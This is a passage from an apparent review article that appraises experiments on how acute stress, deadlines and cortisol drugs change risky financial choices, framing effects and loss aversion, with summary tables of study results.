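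Two other experiments tested gains without losses. Mulay and colleagues found that people choosing between a sure win and a gamble of equal average value gambled slightly less straight after stress. They see this as consistent with the cold-water experiment, which is fair for gains. Aguirre (2013), in *Stress, Risk, and Reward in Financial Decision-Making*, ran a pilot study under Porcelli's supervision in which 67 Rutgers students chose between a sure $25 and gambles such as a 50% chance of $80 or a 20% chance of $50. Cold water made no difference to their choices, whether Aguirre timed it to catch the fast stress response or the later rise in cortisol. But with only 20 students at each delay, she could easily have missed an effect as small as Mulay's.

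Buckert and colleagues found the opposite. Their participants chose between a sure gain of 10 points and a gamble that offered a one in three, one in two or two in three chance of winning 15, 20 or 30 points. Cortisol responders gambled 54% of the time, compared with 41% for controls and 39% for non-responders. Participants saw no results during the task, so learning from wins and losses cannot explain the difference.

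But everyone in the stress group had gone through the same stress procedure, and more than half of them gambled no more than the controls did. The stress group as a whole gambled on about 46% of these choices, which was not significantly different from the controls' rate. The team acknowledges that the responders may have liked risk more to begin with. The responders' heart rates had also risen more (by 33 beats per minute, against 20 among non-responders), so it isn't clear that cortisol was the important difference.

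Pain seems to make people take more risks with gains too. In the first round of the pain experiment, people in pain chose the risky gain 74% of the time, compared with 55% for the others. The effect was about as large as the one in Pabst's loss game (d = 0.69) and opposite to the one in the cold-water experiment. If the pain of cold water affected Porcelli and Delgado's volunteers in the same way, some other part of the stress response must have outweighed it.

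Stress could still have a weak effect that changes choices only when two options are about equally good. All the choices in the cold-water experiment and in Mulay's were between such options, and Yamakawa's students became more cautious only when the options' average payoffs matched. When one option was clearly worth more, the students tended to take it, stressed or not. This would also fit Pabst's dice game, where the safer bets were always worth more and stress didn't affect choices about gains. It doesn't fit Buckert's responders, who gambled more on gains across a mixture of good, bad and equal gambles.

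### When the odds are unknown

Besides the difference between gains and losses, it might matter whether people know the probabilities. In many real decisions they don't, a situation economists call ambiguity. Most people dislike ambiguity and will often choose a gamble with known odds over one with unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the unknown odds are worse.

Buckert and colleagues tested whether stress changes this dislike. They drew the odds of each gamble as a coloured bar, and in one part of the task they covered a third, half or all of the bar with a grey block. Participants chose between this gamble and one with a visible 50% chance of 20 points. The researchers told participants that a computer had set the hidden odds and that every possibility under the block was equally likely.

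Responders chose the hidden gamble 50% of the time, non-responders 49% and controls 48%. Stress did not make participants more or less willing to accept unknown odds. However, both options in this part were gambles, so the result doesn't show how stressed people would choose between unknown odds and a sure thing. The hidden odds were also less uncertain than those in real life, where nobody can promise that all the possibilities are equally likely.

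### Does the gap itself change?

To show that stress widens or narrows the difference between choices about gains and choices about losses, researchers need to directly compare its effects on the two kinds of choice. Statisticians call this a test of the interaction.

Pabst and colleagues tested whether the effect of stress differed between the two games and found no significant interaction, although their title refers to "differences for gains and losses". They don't report the exact p-value, but their other results imply that it was about 0.2. Stressed players were also very slightly more cautious in the gains game, so the data fit a small general increase in caution about as well as they fit an effect specific to losses. With 20 people in each of four groups, the study could reliably detect an interaction only if the effect of stress differed between the games by about 0.9 standard deviations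 or more.

The same caution applies to Buckert's results, which give only weak support for an effect limited to gains. Averaged over gains, losses and mixed gambles, the responders gambled 49% of the time and the controls 41%. Since each type had the same number of trials, responders must also have gambled about five percentage points more than controls, on average, across losses and mixed gambles. The team analysed each type separately because of a borderline interaction (p = 0.055) between group, gamble type and how good the gamble was.

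Of the three follow-up experiments, only the smallest, by Yamakawa and colleagues, found a statistically significant difference between the effect of stress on choices about gains and its effect on choices about losses. This difference also depended on how good the gamble was.

### What the value formula predicts

In the formula that Sokol-Hessner and colleagues used, a stronger reflection effect would appear as a lower ρ. If stress lowered someone's ρ from 0.92 to 0.70, the sure gain they valued as much as a coin toss for $100 or nothing would fall from $47 to $37. Offered a choice between the toss and a sure $40, they would toss the coin when unstressed and take the $40 when stressed.

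When the gains become losses, the first person finds a coin toss between losing $100 and losing nothing as bad as a sure loss of $47, so they would pay $40 to avoid it. The second person finds the toss only as bad as a sure loss of $37, so they would rather toss the coin than pay $40.

Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found no such fall in 120 people, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out anything close to this example. They also used cold water, so the type of stressor can't easily explain why their result differs from Porcelli and Delgado's. But they included no choices between losses alone and used a single ρ for gains and losses, so they partly assumed what would happen with losses instead of measuring it.

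Their gambles also all had 50% odds, whereas Porcelli and Delgado's volunteers chose between likely and unlikely outcomes. If stress changed how people weigh probabilities, it could alter choices in Porcelli and Delgado's task but have almost no effect on 50% gambles. The null result is therefore good evidence against a change in how people value amounts of money, at least for gains, but it doesn't show whether stress changed how the volunteers weighed probabilities in the 2009 study.

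### Does stress replace deliberation with habit?

Porcelli and Delgado attributed their result to a shift under stress from careful thinking to automatic reactions. They proposed that people automatically tend to avoid risk with gains and take risks to escape losses, and that stress strengthens this tendency by weakening the deliberation that normally restrains it. Yu (2016), in *Stress potentiates decision biases*, developed this idea into a general hypothesis, the "stress induced deliberation-to-intuition" model. Yu cites earlier findings that stressed people act more out of habit, are slower to revise a first judgement and rely more on gut feelings in social situations.

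There is decent evidence that stress interferes with careful thinking. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields et al., 2016), a meta-analysis, found that stress impairs working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and use it) and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between tasks or rules). Someone comparing two gambles needs working memory to combine the amounts with the odds.

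The same meta-analysis found that stress made people worse at ignoring distractions but better at stopping themselves from making a habitual response. Shields and colleagues describe the overall effect as "greater control over actions", which is hard to reconcile with Yu's idea that stressed people are controlled by their automatic reactions. Dang (2017) objected that the team had put several tasks in the wrong categories, so its conclusion about self-control might be misleading. Shields (2017) replied that the categories followed earlier research and that Dang's alternatives had little support. A separate experiment, Shields et al. (2016), found that acute stress improved people's scores on a test of decision-making competence.

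A drug experiment supports Yu more directly. *Exogenous cortisol causes a shift from deliberative to intuitive thinking* gave people hydrocortisone (a drug form of cortisol), yohimbine (which increases noradrenaline), both or a placebo, and then a short test of trick questions. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. People who had taken hydrocortisone gave more of these tempting wrong answers, and yohimbine had no effect.

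That is good evidence that cortisol can make people more intuitive, but it doesn't explain the results of the cold-water experiment well, because people in that experiment probably chose before their cortisol had risen much.

The most thorough recent test found no shift toward habit under stress. In *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 129 people in total. Participants first learned which of two keys would turn a picture's background blue or orange. Half then went through a stressor, either the Trier test or ice water combined with mental arithmetic. Ten minutes later, all participants practised pressing one key for each of eight pictures, nearly 800 times in all. The correct key won points for half of the pictures and prevented a loss of points for the other half. The points were worth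 real money.

In the final part, participants again had to produce a given colour, sometimes with the key they had practised for that picture and sometimes with the other one. They were slower and made more mistakes when they needed the other key, which shows that the training had created a habit. But the habit interfered just as much in the control group as in the stressed group, with Bayes factors of about 5 in favour of no difference for both mistakes and speed. The result was the same whether the habit was learned by winning points or by avoiding losses, and also in an analysis of the stressed participants whose cortisol had clearly risen.

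In some earlier experiments, stressed people kept choosing an action that had once earned a reward, even after they no longer wanted the reward. Zwosta and colleagues report that a more recent attempt to repeat this finding failed, and that other studies found the effect only in some participants, such as those with low working memory capacity. Their own experiments also make it doubtful that stress generally shifts people towards habit. But a key press learned in an afternoon may have little in common with a lifelong dislike of risking a sure gain, so Porcelli and Delgado could still be right about risk even if they are wrong about habits in general.

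If stress strengthens automatic reactions to risk, it should also strengthen the framing effect. But Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015) found no change in the effect when they threatened 83 people with electric shocks (*The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*).

Choices about risk are hard to use as evidence for or against Yu, because researchers can interpret the same choice as either automatic or deliberate. Yamakawa's students and Mulay's participants both became a little more cautious with equal gains. Mulay and colleagues took this as a sign of less deliberation, since a sure win takes less effort to evaluate than a gamble. Yamakawa and colleagues concluded that their students were deliberating more, arguing that students who played safe out of habit would have avoided good gambles as well as equal ones, which these students did not do.

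Both teams looked for supporting evidence in the body, and again reached opposite conclusions. Mulay's brain scans showed less activity after stress in part of the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning. But activity fell for both risky and safe choices, so the drop doesn't explain why people chose the safe option more often. In Yamakawa's experiment, the stressed students' hearts slowed more after they saw the results of gambles on equal gains. A brief slowing of the heart is a sign of attention, and people acting out of habit would not be expected to pay closer attention.

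The pace of the task might explain why the cold-water result has been hard to repeat. Porcelli and Delgado (2017), in *Stress and Decision Making*, note that their volunteers made many similar choices under time pressure, which may have encouraged them to react automatically. Later experimenters offered more varied choices and more time. Time pressure seems to widen the difference between gains and losses even without a stressor. *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking* found that people who had to answer quickly were more cautious with gains and bolder with losses than people who had to wait before answering, although the result for gains did not appear in one of its four samples.

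Porcelli and Delgado's volunteers had the same time limit with and without stress, however, so haste alone cannot have produced the difference. Stress would have to add to the effect of haste, perhaps because people with impaired working memory need longer to compare two gambles. None of the four experiments on gains and losses varied both stress and the time allowed.

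## Does pressure strengthen the effect of wording alone?

Testing for a true framing effect requires describing the same outcomes in different words, which none of the four experiments on gains and losses did. The best-known example of the effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of people a problem about a disease.

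Both groups read that the United States was preparing for an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. The first group was told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, while the other had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. The second group was told that 400 people would die under one programme, while under the other there was a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. The two versions describe the same programmes, but 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second.

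Prospect theory explains this as a change of reference point. When outcomes are described as lives saved, the starting point is 600 deaths and each survivor is a gain, but when they are described as deaths, the starting point is zero deaths and each death is a loss. With ρ at 0.92, the estimate from the coin-toss experiment, the gamble is worth about 92% as much as saving 200 people for certain, but it is about 97% as bad as 400 certain deaths. Because ρ was estimated from choices about money, these percentages illustrate only the direction of the effect.

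Some of the effect may also come from what the descriptions leave out, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400. Gangemi, Rizzotto and colleagues (2025), in *Guilt emotion and decision-making under uncertainty*, note that small changes, such as stating both the number saved and the number who die, have removed or reversed the effect.

### Experiments that changed more than the words

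Robinson and colleagues list the cold-water experiment as evidence that stress strengthens the framing effect, and the experiments by Pabst and colleagues and by Buckert and colleagues as evidence that stress weakens it. But all three experiments changed the outcomes as well as the wording.

We can't assume that a result from one kind of experiment holds for the other, because stress could affect framing in two ways. It could make people more cautious with gains and bolder with losses, which would show up in both kinds of experiment. Or it could make them less likely to notice that two descriptions mean the same thing, which would show up only in experiments where the outcomes match.

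### A one-second deadline

The best evidence on pressure and wording comes from experiments that limited people's time. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016), in *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, gave 195 students in California a series of imaginary sums, such as $78. The students could take a sure $20 or gamble, with a 26% chance of keeping the full sum and a 74% chance of losing it all. The sure option was worded "Keep $20" in half the choices and "Lose $58" in the other half. In one set of choices, the students had as long as they liked and took about two seconds per choice on average, while in the other set they had one second per choice.

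The deadline widened the gap between the two wordings from 19 percentage points to 34, whereas random clicking would have narrowed it. But the instructions and feedback also differed. The researchers told students to respond quickly when there was a deadline and, in most versions, to maximise their money when there wasn't, and they showed the result of each choice only when there was no deadline. They removed these differences in two further experiments, which paid small amounts of real money, and the gap still grew under the deadline.

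Two other teams have since run very similar experiments that tracked eye movements. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, preregistered a replication of the original experiment with students in Toronto, who could earn up to five Canadian dollars. The framing effect roughly doubled under the deadline, from d = 0.75 to d = 1.52. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, used points that were never converted into money and again gave different feedback with and without the deadline.

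The table gives the percentage of choices in which people gambled, first with more time and then with less.

| Experiment | People | Time allowed | "Keep" wording | "Lose" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, first | 195 | Unlimited, then 1 second | 40 → 31 | 59 → 65 | 19 → 34 |
| Guo and colleagues, second | 13 | Unlimited, then 1.25 seconds | 54 → 49 | 66 → 68 | 13 → 18 |
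| Guo and colleagues, third | 52 | 3 seconds, then 1 second | 58 → 51 | 62 → 65 | 4 → 14 |
| Roberts and colleagues | 45 | Unlimited, then 1 second | 52 → 34 | 64 → 64 | 12 → 30 |
| Gong and colleagues, first | 26 | Unlimited, then 1 second | 36 → 11 | 49 → 85 | 13 → 74 |

The last row needs some caution because the published figures conflict. Gong and colleagues report that people gambled 49% of the time with "lose" wording and no deadline. But when they split the same choices by which side of the screen showed the sure option, the rates were 69% and 57%. Each side came up equally often, so the overall rate should be about 63%. The gap would then have grown from about 28 points to 74, still by far the largest increase in the table.

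In the Toronto experiment, the whole increase came from the "keep" wording. The deadline made people more likely to take a sure gain but did not change their choices about losses. When Roberts and colleagues re-examined the earlier data, they also found that deadlines affected choices about losses less than choices about gains, and sometimes not at all. Most of this evidence suggests that a deadline makes people more cautious about gains to a greater extent than it makes them take risks to avoid losses.

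Longer deadlines may instead weaken the framing effect. In 1993 Ola Svenson and Lehman Benson gave people 40 seconds for problems that included the disease problem, and found that the limit made the effect smaller. Guo and colleagues suggest that people with 40 seconds use different strategies from people with one second. Roberts and colleagues point to the materials, because deadlines have tended to strengthen framing when the options appear as pictures, such as pie charts, and to weaken it when people have to read a lot of text. Perhaps hurried readers take in less of the wording.

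### Where people look when they are hurried

Guo and colleagues took their results as support for the idea that framing effects come from fast, emotional thinking, which slower reasoning corrects if there is time. The eye-tracking in Toronto suggests a simpler explanation, that people run out of time to look at both options.

With the deadline, people made 54% of their choices after looking at only one option or at one spot within it, compared with 12% without the deadline. People who had looked at only one option nearly always chose it, so where they looked first mattered. The sure option was a pie chart in a single shade, one shade for keeping and another for losing, so people could partly tell the options apart from the corner of the eye. With "keep" wording, they looked at the gamble first 42% of the time without a deadline and 32% with one. With "lose" wording, the figures were 58% and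 60%. These shifts match the choices, which the deadline also changed only with "keep" wording.

People may look first at the option they already favour, so the match doesn't prove that looking caused the choices. Gong and colleagues tested this more directly in a second experiment with 24 students, showing one option half a second before the other. Under the deadline, students facing a sure loss gambled 71% of the time when the gamble appeared first and 53% when the sure loss did. With "keep" wording, the order made no significant difference.

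In that experiment, the deadline did not significantly increase the framing effect overall (p = 0.10), but its effect depended on which option appeared first. Calculating from the published averages, the gap between the wordings under the deadline was about 34 points when the gamble came first and 24 when the sure option did, so a half-second change in the display removed nearly a third of the gap. The sample may have been too small to detect a moderate overall effect, but both gaps are much smaller than the 74-point gap in the team's first experiment.

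The eye-tracking from that first experiment broadly agrees with Toronto's. Students looked longer at the gamble when they had no deadline and longer at the sure option when they did. But the average looking times under the deadline, 616 milliseconds for the sure option and 502 for the gamble, add up to more than the one second the students had, so the exact figures are doubtful, though the direction of the shift may be right.

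### How a deadline differs from stress

Time pressure limits how long someone has to look, read and calculate, and it ends once they choose. Acute stress can continue long after the event that caused it, and a stressed person may have plenty of time to decide. A one-second deadline may well be stressful, but none of these three teams reported measuring heart rate or cortisol, so their results don't show whether participants were stressed. If participants simply ran out of time to look, that could explain the results without stress.

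Stress and time pressure are easy to confuse because some stress procedures include deadlines. Mulay and colleagues caused stress with an arithmetic task that always allowed less time than the person's average response time. That deadline could affect the later gambles only through lingering stress or tiredness. In the cold-water experiment, the gambles themselves had a time limit, so the result may hold only for people who are both stressed and short of time.

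A finding about deadlines may not apply to stress. Someone who gives a frightening speech and then has ten seconds to choose can look at both options several times, so the process that seems to have produced the Toronto result would have little effect. Stress can also impair working memory, which might make it harder to see that keeping $20 of $78 is the same as losing $58, even with no deadline. To separate the effects of stress and deadlines, researchers would need to vary both in the same experiment, with outcomes that differ only in wording. None of the experiments on wording described here did this.

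### Stress and wording without a deadline

One experiment found that stress weakened a framing effect, though the choices were about generosity. In *Acute stress counteracts framing-induced generosity boosts in social discounting*, Schweda, Margittai and Kalenscher (2020) studied 101 young men. For ten minutes, half alternated between holding a hand in ice water and doing arithmetic in front of a camera and unfriendly experimenters. The others used warm water and counted to 25. Immediately afterwards, the men divided sums of €13 to €17 between themselves and eight other people, who ranged from the person they felt closest to, to a stranger.

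In the "give" version, the man started with the money and decided how much to hand over. In the "take" version, the other person started with it and the man decided how much to take. Both versions allowed the same final splits, and the other person would never learn who had started with the money. Unstressed men left strangers with more in the "take" version, presumably because taking money from someone feels worse than failing to give it.

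Stress roughly halved this effect. With each step from the closest person towards the stranger, the extra generosity in the "take" version grew by about 43 cents among unstressed men and 21 cents among stressed men. Over all seven steps, that comes to about €3.00 and €1.50. Nearly all of the difference arose because stressed men took more from strangers. The stressed men's cortisol and heart rates had risen by the time they began.

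The published p-value for this difference is below 0.001, but it probably overstates the evidence because the statistical model didn't allow for generosity falling off with distance faster in some men than in others. In the later drug experiment from the same laboratory, neither stress hormone changed how generous people were. Lüpken and colleagues didn't vary the wording in that experiment, so its result is a reason for caution but doesn't count as a failed replication.

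The finding's implications for risk taking are also unclear. Schweda and colleagues think that stress weakened the men's respect for a social rule against harming others, and no such rule applies when someone decides whether to gamble with their own $78. The experiment does, however, count against the idea that stress strengthens every effect of wording.

For risky choices, the closest test is an experiment by Robinson and colleagues, who threatened 83 people with electric shocks. In each choice, participants received between £25 and £100 and had four seconds to choose between a gamble and a sure amount. The sure amount was described either as keeping part of the money or as losing the rest. Participants read on the screen that they were safe for half of the task and at risk of shock for the other half. They received one unpleasant shock at an unpredictable moment in each block of choices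 under threat. They rated their anxiety at about 6 out of 10 under threat and 2 out of 10 when safe.

People gambled 54% of the time when the sure option mentioned losing and 37% when it mentioned keeping. The threat did not change that difference (p = 0.72), and the data were 7.6 times as probable if only the wording mattered as they were if stress mattered too. People chose faster under threat when the sure option mentioned keeping, but they did not shift towards sure gains the way people do under a one-second deadline.

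In all three of Guo's experiments, the deadline increased the framing effect by about 0.65 times the typical spread in individual changes. Robinson's experiment was large enough that its results are hard to reconcile with an effect of stress larger than about 0.26 on the same scale, in either direction. If the threat of a shock strengthens the effect of wording on risky choices, it does so much less than a one-second deadline.

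Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger threat, higher stakes or less time might have changed the result. Their design was also poorly suited to detecting slow effects. The same people alternated between threat and safe blocks of about two minutes each, so any cortisol released under threat would still have been in their blood during the safe blocks that followed. An effect of cortisol on framing could therefore have shifted choices in both conditions similarly, leaving no detectable difference between them.

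## What does cortisol do, and does the time since the stressor matter?

On average, cortisol seems to have little or no effect on risk taking. In *Unpacking the link between hormonal fluctuations and risk taking*, Bo Yuan and colleagues combined 66 results on cortisol from 3,933 people and found an average effect of g = −0.04 (95% interval from −0.17 to 0.09). Using the same method, they found small increases in risk taking with testosterone (g = 0.22) and estradiol (g = 0.20), so the method could detect a weak hormonal effect.

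The interval excludes the 0.17 that Starcke and Brand found for stress, but the two figures measure different things. Stress does much more than raise cortisol, and Yuan's team also included studies that compared people's natural cortisol levels with their willingness to take risks.

An average near zero can also result from real effects that cancel out. Suppose cortisol raised risk taking by 0.3 in half the studies and lowered it by 0.3 in the other half. The average would be zero, and with enough studies the interval around it would be narrow, because the interval shows how precisely the average is known, not how much the studies differ. Researchers have suggested that the direction of the effect might depend on how long cortisol stays high, whether noradrenaline is high at the same time, how many minutes have passed since the stressor, and the person's sex.

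Drug trials are the most direct way to test the first two. Hydrocortisone raises cortisol without a speech or ice water, and researchers can randomly assign who takes it, unlike who is a cortisol responder. But a drug doesn't reproduce all the effects of stress. *Do stress hormones influence choice?* (Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez et al., 2024) reviewed 17 drug studies and noted that people who take these drugs often don't feel stressed. A real stressor also affects other brain chemicals, such as serotonin and opioids.

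### A week of extra cortisol

John Coates and Joe Herbert measured cortisol in traders in the City of London and found that it rose by 68% over eight days as the market became more volatile. This finding didn't show whether cortisol changes how much risk a trader takes, because a volatile market is itself a reason for caution. In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences*, Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues (2014) used hydrocortisone to reproduce the rise in 36 volunteers who were not exposed to a volatile market.

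Each volunteer took capsules for two eight-day periods with a break between them. For 28 of them, the capsules held hydrocortisone in one period and a placebo in the other. The remaining eight took the placebo both times so that the researchers could check whether practice alone changed people's choices. They found no sign that it did. The researchers set each dose by body weight and spread it over the day. Compared with placebo, cortisol was 235% higher 90 minutes after the first dose and 69% higher over the eight days.

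On the first and last day of each period, the volunteers made 45 choices between gambles over gains, and the researchers paid out one choice at random. In one pair, the safer gamble paid either £60 or £90, with an average of about £64. The riskier one averaged about £71 and paid £90 more often, but the published figures imply that it also had a one in eight chance of paying nothing.

On the first day, hydrocortisone made no significant difference (p = 0.33), even though cortisol was more than three times the placebo level. By the last day, the volunteers had become more cautious (p = 0.022). Under the value formula, the sure amount that a person likes as much as a coin toss for £100 or nothing is:

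sure amount = 100 × 0.5^(1/ρ)

With placebo, ρ was about 0.50, which means the volunteers would have given up the coin toss for £25. After a week of hydrocortisone, ρ was about 0.35, and they would have accepted £14.

The longer course also changed how men, but not women, weighed probabilities. Men gave even more weight to small probabilities and reacted less to differences between large ones. When the researchers allowed for this change, the volunteers were still more cautious after a week of hydrocortisone (p = 0.023).

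The amount of cortisol can't explain why choices changed only on the last day, since the level was much higher on the first. How long it had stayed high is a more likely explanation, and Kandasamy's team had predicted this. But only 28 people took the drug, and the team compared each day's choices with placebo without testing whether the first-day and last-day effects differed.

A week of raised cortisol is closer to chronic stress than to the aftermath of a speech or a plunge into ice water, so only the first-day result bears on acute stress. That result agrees with Yuan's average. Kandasamy's team suggests that lasting rises in cortisol could deepen a financial crisis by making investors cautious when the market needs buyers. The trial didn't test that idea directly, because its volunteers came from the general public and chose only between gains.

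### A single large dose

In *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015) found that young men took more risk after one dose of hydrocortisone. The men received 100 mg on one visit and a placebo on another, at least a week apart. An hour after each tablet, they played a trading game that began with £10 of real money. In each of 80 rounds, they decided how much to invest in each of two imaginary stocks, with five seconds for each decision. They saw only a graph of past prices. Every ten rounds, the computer could switch a stock between calm and volatile without telling them.

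After hydrocortisone, the men invested 70% more in volatile stocks (p = 0.030) and about the same as before in stable ones. Their forecasts of the next price did not change significantly, so they don't seem to have become more optimistic. Cueva's team concluded that cortisol directly increased their willingness to take risks.

There are reasons to be careful with this result. Four of the 34 men did not return for the second visit, and the researchers excluded another man, an experienced gambler who had earned eight or nine times as much as the others. Among the remaining 29, those who started with the placebo increased their investment in volatile stocks by 177% on the second visit, while those who started with hydrocortisone reduced theirs by only 13%. The drug's effect was still significant in a test that allowed for practice (p = 0.018), but such uneven changes suggest the measure was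 noisy.

The measure also subtracts short sales, which are bets that a price will fall, from purchases. Betting against a volatile stock is about as risky as betting on it. A man who stopped short-selling volatile stocks would appear to have invested more in them, even though he was taking less risk.

The same team ran an experiment without drugs, in which 142 men and women traded shares with each other in groups of about ten. Men with higher cortisol beforehand traded more in the opening period. In the 11 markets that included men, prices also strayed further from the shares' true value when average cortisol was higher. These are only correlations, and the researchers could not tell whether the men's cortisol was always high or had risen because they were about to trade.

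Cueva's team attributed the difference between their result and Kandasamy's to duration, proposing that a short rise in cortisol makes people take more risks and a long one makes them take fewer. Duration can't be the whole explanation, because Kandasamy's volunteers had also taken only one dose when they first chose between gambles, and the dose had no clear effect on their choices.

The dose might matter. Cueva's team chose one near the top of the range that researchers use, to imitate a major market shock, while Kandasamy's team aimed for levels found in moderately stressed people. The tasks also differed. Kandasamy's volunteers saw the odds of every gamble, but the men in Cueva's study had to judge each stock's risk from a moving graph. Cortisol could have affected that judgement without making risk more attractive.

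### Cortisol and noradrenaline together

Hydrocortisone alone raises cortisol but not noradrenaline. In *Combined Effects of Glucocorticoid and Noradrenergic Activity on Loss Aversion*, Margittai, Nave and colleagues (2017) tested two opposing predictions about what happens when both are raised. If both hormones make people more alert to threats, raising them together should increase loss aversion. But if cortisol makes rewards more attractive when noradrenaline is also high, gains should matter nearly as much as losses, and loss aversion should fall.

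The researchers gave 92 men hydrocortisone, yohimbine (which increases noradrenaline), both or a placebo. After 45 minutes, the men began a set of tasks that included 40 choices between a sure amount and a coin toss. For instance, a man might choose between a sure €2 and a toss that would win him €4 or cost him €3. The computer selected each question based on his earlier answers, to estimate his risk attitude (ρ) and loss aversion (λ) as precisely as possible.

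Men who had taken both drugs were less loss averse than those who had taken only hydrocortisone (d = 0.73) or only yohimbine (d = 0.76). The drugs, alone or together, did not significantly change ρ or how consistently the men chose. Margittai's team took this as support for the second prediction.

Stress raises both hormones, however, so the relevant comparison for judging its effect is between men given both drugs and men given the placebo. The paper reports no separate test of this difference, but its other statistics imply that it was only about d = 0.3, which could easily be due to chance with 23 men in one group and 22 in the other. The larger differences probably arose partly because men on a single drug were somewhat more loss averse than men on the placebo. A small or absent effect of the combination would fit the ice-water experiment by Sokol-Hessner and colleagues, in which stress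 barely changed loss aversion.

Chumbley, Krajbich and colleagues (2014), in *Endogenous Cortisol Predicts Decreased Loss Aversion in Young Men*, found that men with higher natural cortisol were less loss averse. But hydrocortisone alone did not reduce loss aversion in Margittai's trial, so something else about men with high cortisol may explain the correlation.

The main results of the three trials are:

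| Trial | Treatment before the choices | Kind of choice | Result compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandasamy and colleagues, first day | One dose set by body weight, 90 minutes earlier | Gambles over gains, odds stated | No clear change |
| Kandasamy and colleagues, last day | Three doses a day for a week | Gambles over gains, odds stated | More caution |
| Cueva and colleagues | 100 mg, an hour earlier | Stocks, odds unknown | More money in volatile stocks |
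| Margittai and colleagues | 20 mg, with or without yohimbine, at least 45 minutes earlier | Coin tosses with a gain and a loss | No clear change in risk attitude |

Sarmiento and colleagues reviewed 17 studies and found no effect of cortisol drugs on loss aversion, but a probable time-dependent effect on risk taking. Drugs that increase noradrenaline changed neither. Studies that combined the two kinds of drug had conflicting results. The reviewers think differences in dose and participants' sex could explain the conflict.

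### Safer choices first, riskier ones later

Timing could also explain why experiments with real stressors disagree. Sarmiento and colleagues cite five experiments that used both the Trier test and the balloon task. Two found less risk taking under stress, two found more and one found no change, so differences in stressor and task can't explain all of the disagreement.

In *A few minutes make all the difference*, Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013) were the first of the teams discussed here to vary the delay deliberately. They expected the early rise in noradrenaline to improve decisions and the later rise in cortisol to impair them. They tested forty male students in four groups of ten. One group played the Game of Dice Task five minutes into the Trier test, after preparing the speech but before giving it. Another played as soon as the test ended, at 18 minutes, and a third played ten minutes after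 that. The control group read magazines for 18 minutes and then played.

This was the original version of the game, in which every bet can win or lose. A bet on a single number wins or loses €1,000 of imaginary money, and a bet on four numbers wins or loses €100. On average, the single-number bet loses €667 per throw and the four-number bet gains €33, so taking more risk again means playing worse.

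| Group | Compared with controls | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes after the start | Safer | 0.044 |
| 18 minutes | Safer | 0.064 |
| 28 minutes | Riskier | 0.214 |

The differences among the stressed groups were much clearer. Those who played at 28 minutes took more risks than those at 5 minutes (p = 0.001) or 18 minutes (p = 0.002). This is reasonable evidence that the delay affected play, but weak evidence that stress increased risk taking at any delay compared with no stress. The paper's highlights nonetheless state that decisions at 28 minutes were riskier.

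With ten people in a group, a difference from the controls has to be larger than about d = 0.94 to be significant. Chance could easily have made one group unusually careful or reckless. The only control group played after 18 minutes of rest, so there were no unstressed players with the same waiting times as the other two groups.

The hormone results don't fit the team's explanation very well either. By the end of the Trier test, stressed participants had clearly more cortisol than controls, yet the group that played then made safer choices. The team had thought that high noradrenaline might impair play at 18 minutes. When play wasn't impaired, they suggested that noradrenaline had risen only moderately. In the team's other dice experiment, which also began ten minutes after the Trier test, stress didn't affect bets on gains but made bets on losses safer.

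### The opposite order in a larger experiment

Bendahan and colleagues tested almost nine times as many people and found a nearly opposite pattern. In *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time-dependent manner*, 173 people went through a group version of the Trier test and 179 did a quiet reading and counting task. Each person then made their choice at one of three times: straight after the stress, or 20 or 45 minutes after it began.

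Each participant answered only one question about taking a risk for themselves. They stated the lowest chance of winning at which they would gamble on 20 Swiss francs or nothing instead of taking 10 francs for certain. A risk-neutral person would say 50%, and a cautious person would say something higher. The controls averaged about 65%.

Right after stress, people accepted lower chances than controls did (p < 0.01), so they were bolder. At the later times, stress made no clear difference (p = 0.35). The effect of stress changed significantly with time, and the evidence shows that the boldness faded. It does not show that stressed people became more cautious than controls, although the paper describes a swing from bolder to more cautious choices over the hour.

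The last group also differed in more than the time since the stressor. The stress procedure had two parts, a speech and then arithmetic, and this group had recently finished the arithmetic when they chose. Bendahan's team acknowledges that this makes the late result harder to interpret.

Cortisol explained some of the change. People whose cortisol rose sharply took more risk early on, including the 18% of controls who met the team's definition of a cortisol responder. But stressed people whose cortisol did not rise much also took more risk, by about the same amount as these controls, so some other part of the stress response must have contributed.

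A second game gave a different result. It used the same amounts, but an anonymous person would also receive 10 francs if the participant took the sure amount, and nothing if the participant gambled. Most controls who played later demanded better odds when the other person's money was at stake. Stressed people were more willing to gamble than controls overall, and the effect did not vary significantly with time. Similarly, Schweda and colleagues found that stressed men took more from strangers. Any effect of delay may therefore depend on who bears the risk.

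### Do the delays fit together?

The third experiment on timing is the brain-scanning study by Mulay and colleagues, in which people gambled slightly less often right after stress. The stressful arithmetic and the choices each lasted about five minutes. The team kept the whole session to about 20 minutes so that it would end before cortisol peaked. They confirmed the fast stress response by measuring sweating, but they did not measure cortisol.

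Prefrontal activity dropped during the choices, although the team had predicted it would rise because people would need more effort to decide after stress. The same region had been more active during the stressful arithmetic, and the team now suggests that people could not sustain the effort. That explanation is plausible, but the team arrived at it after seeing the result.

The three experiments fit on one timeline:

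| Time since stress began | Pabst and colleagues (gains and losses) | Bendahan and colleagues (gains only) | Mulay and colleagues (gains only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 minutes | Safer | – | Slightly safer |
| Straight after the Trier test or its first part | Safer, borderline | Riskier | – |
| 20 minutes | – | No clear difference | – |
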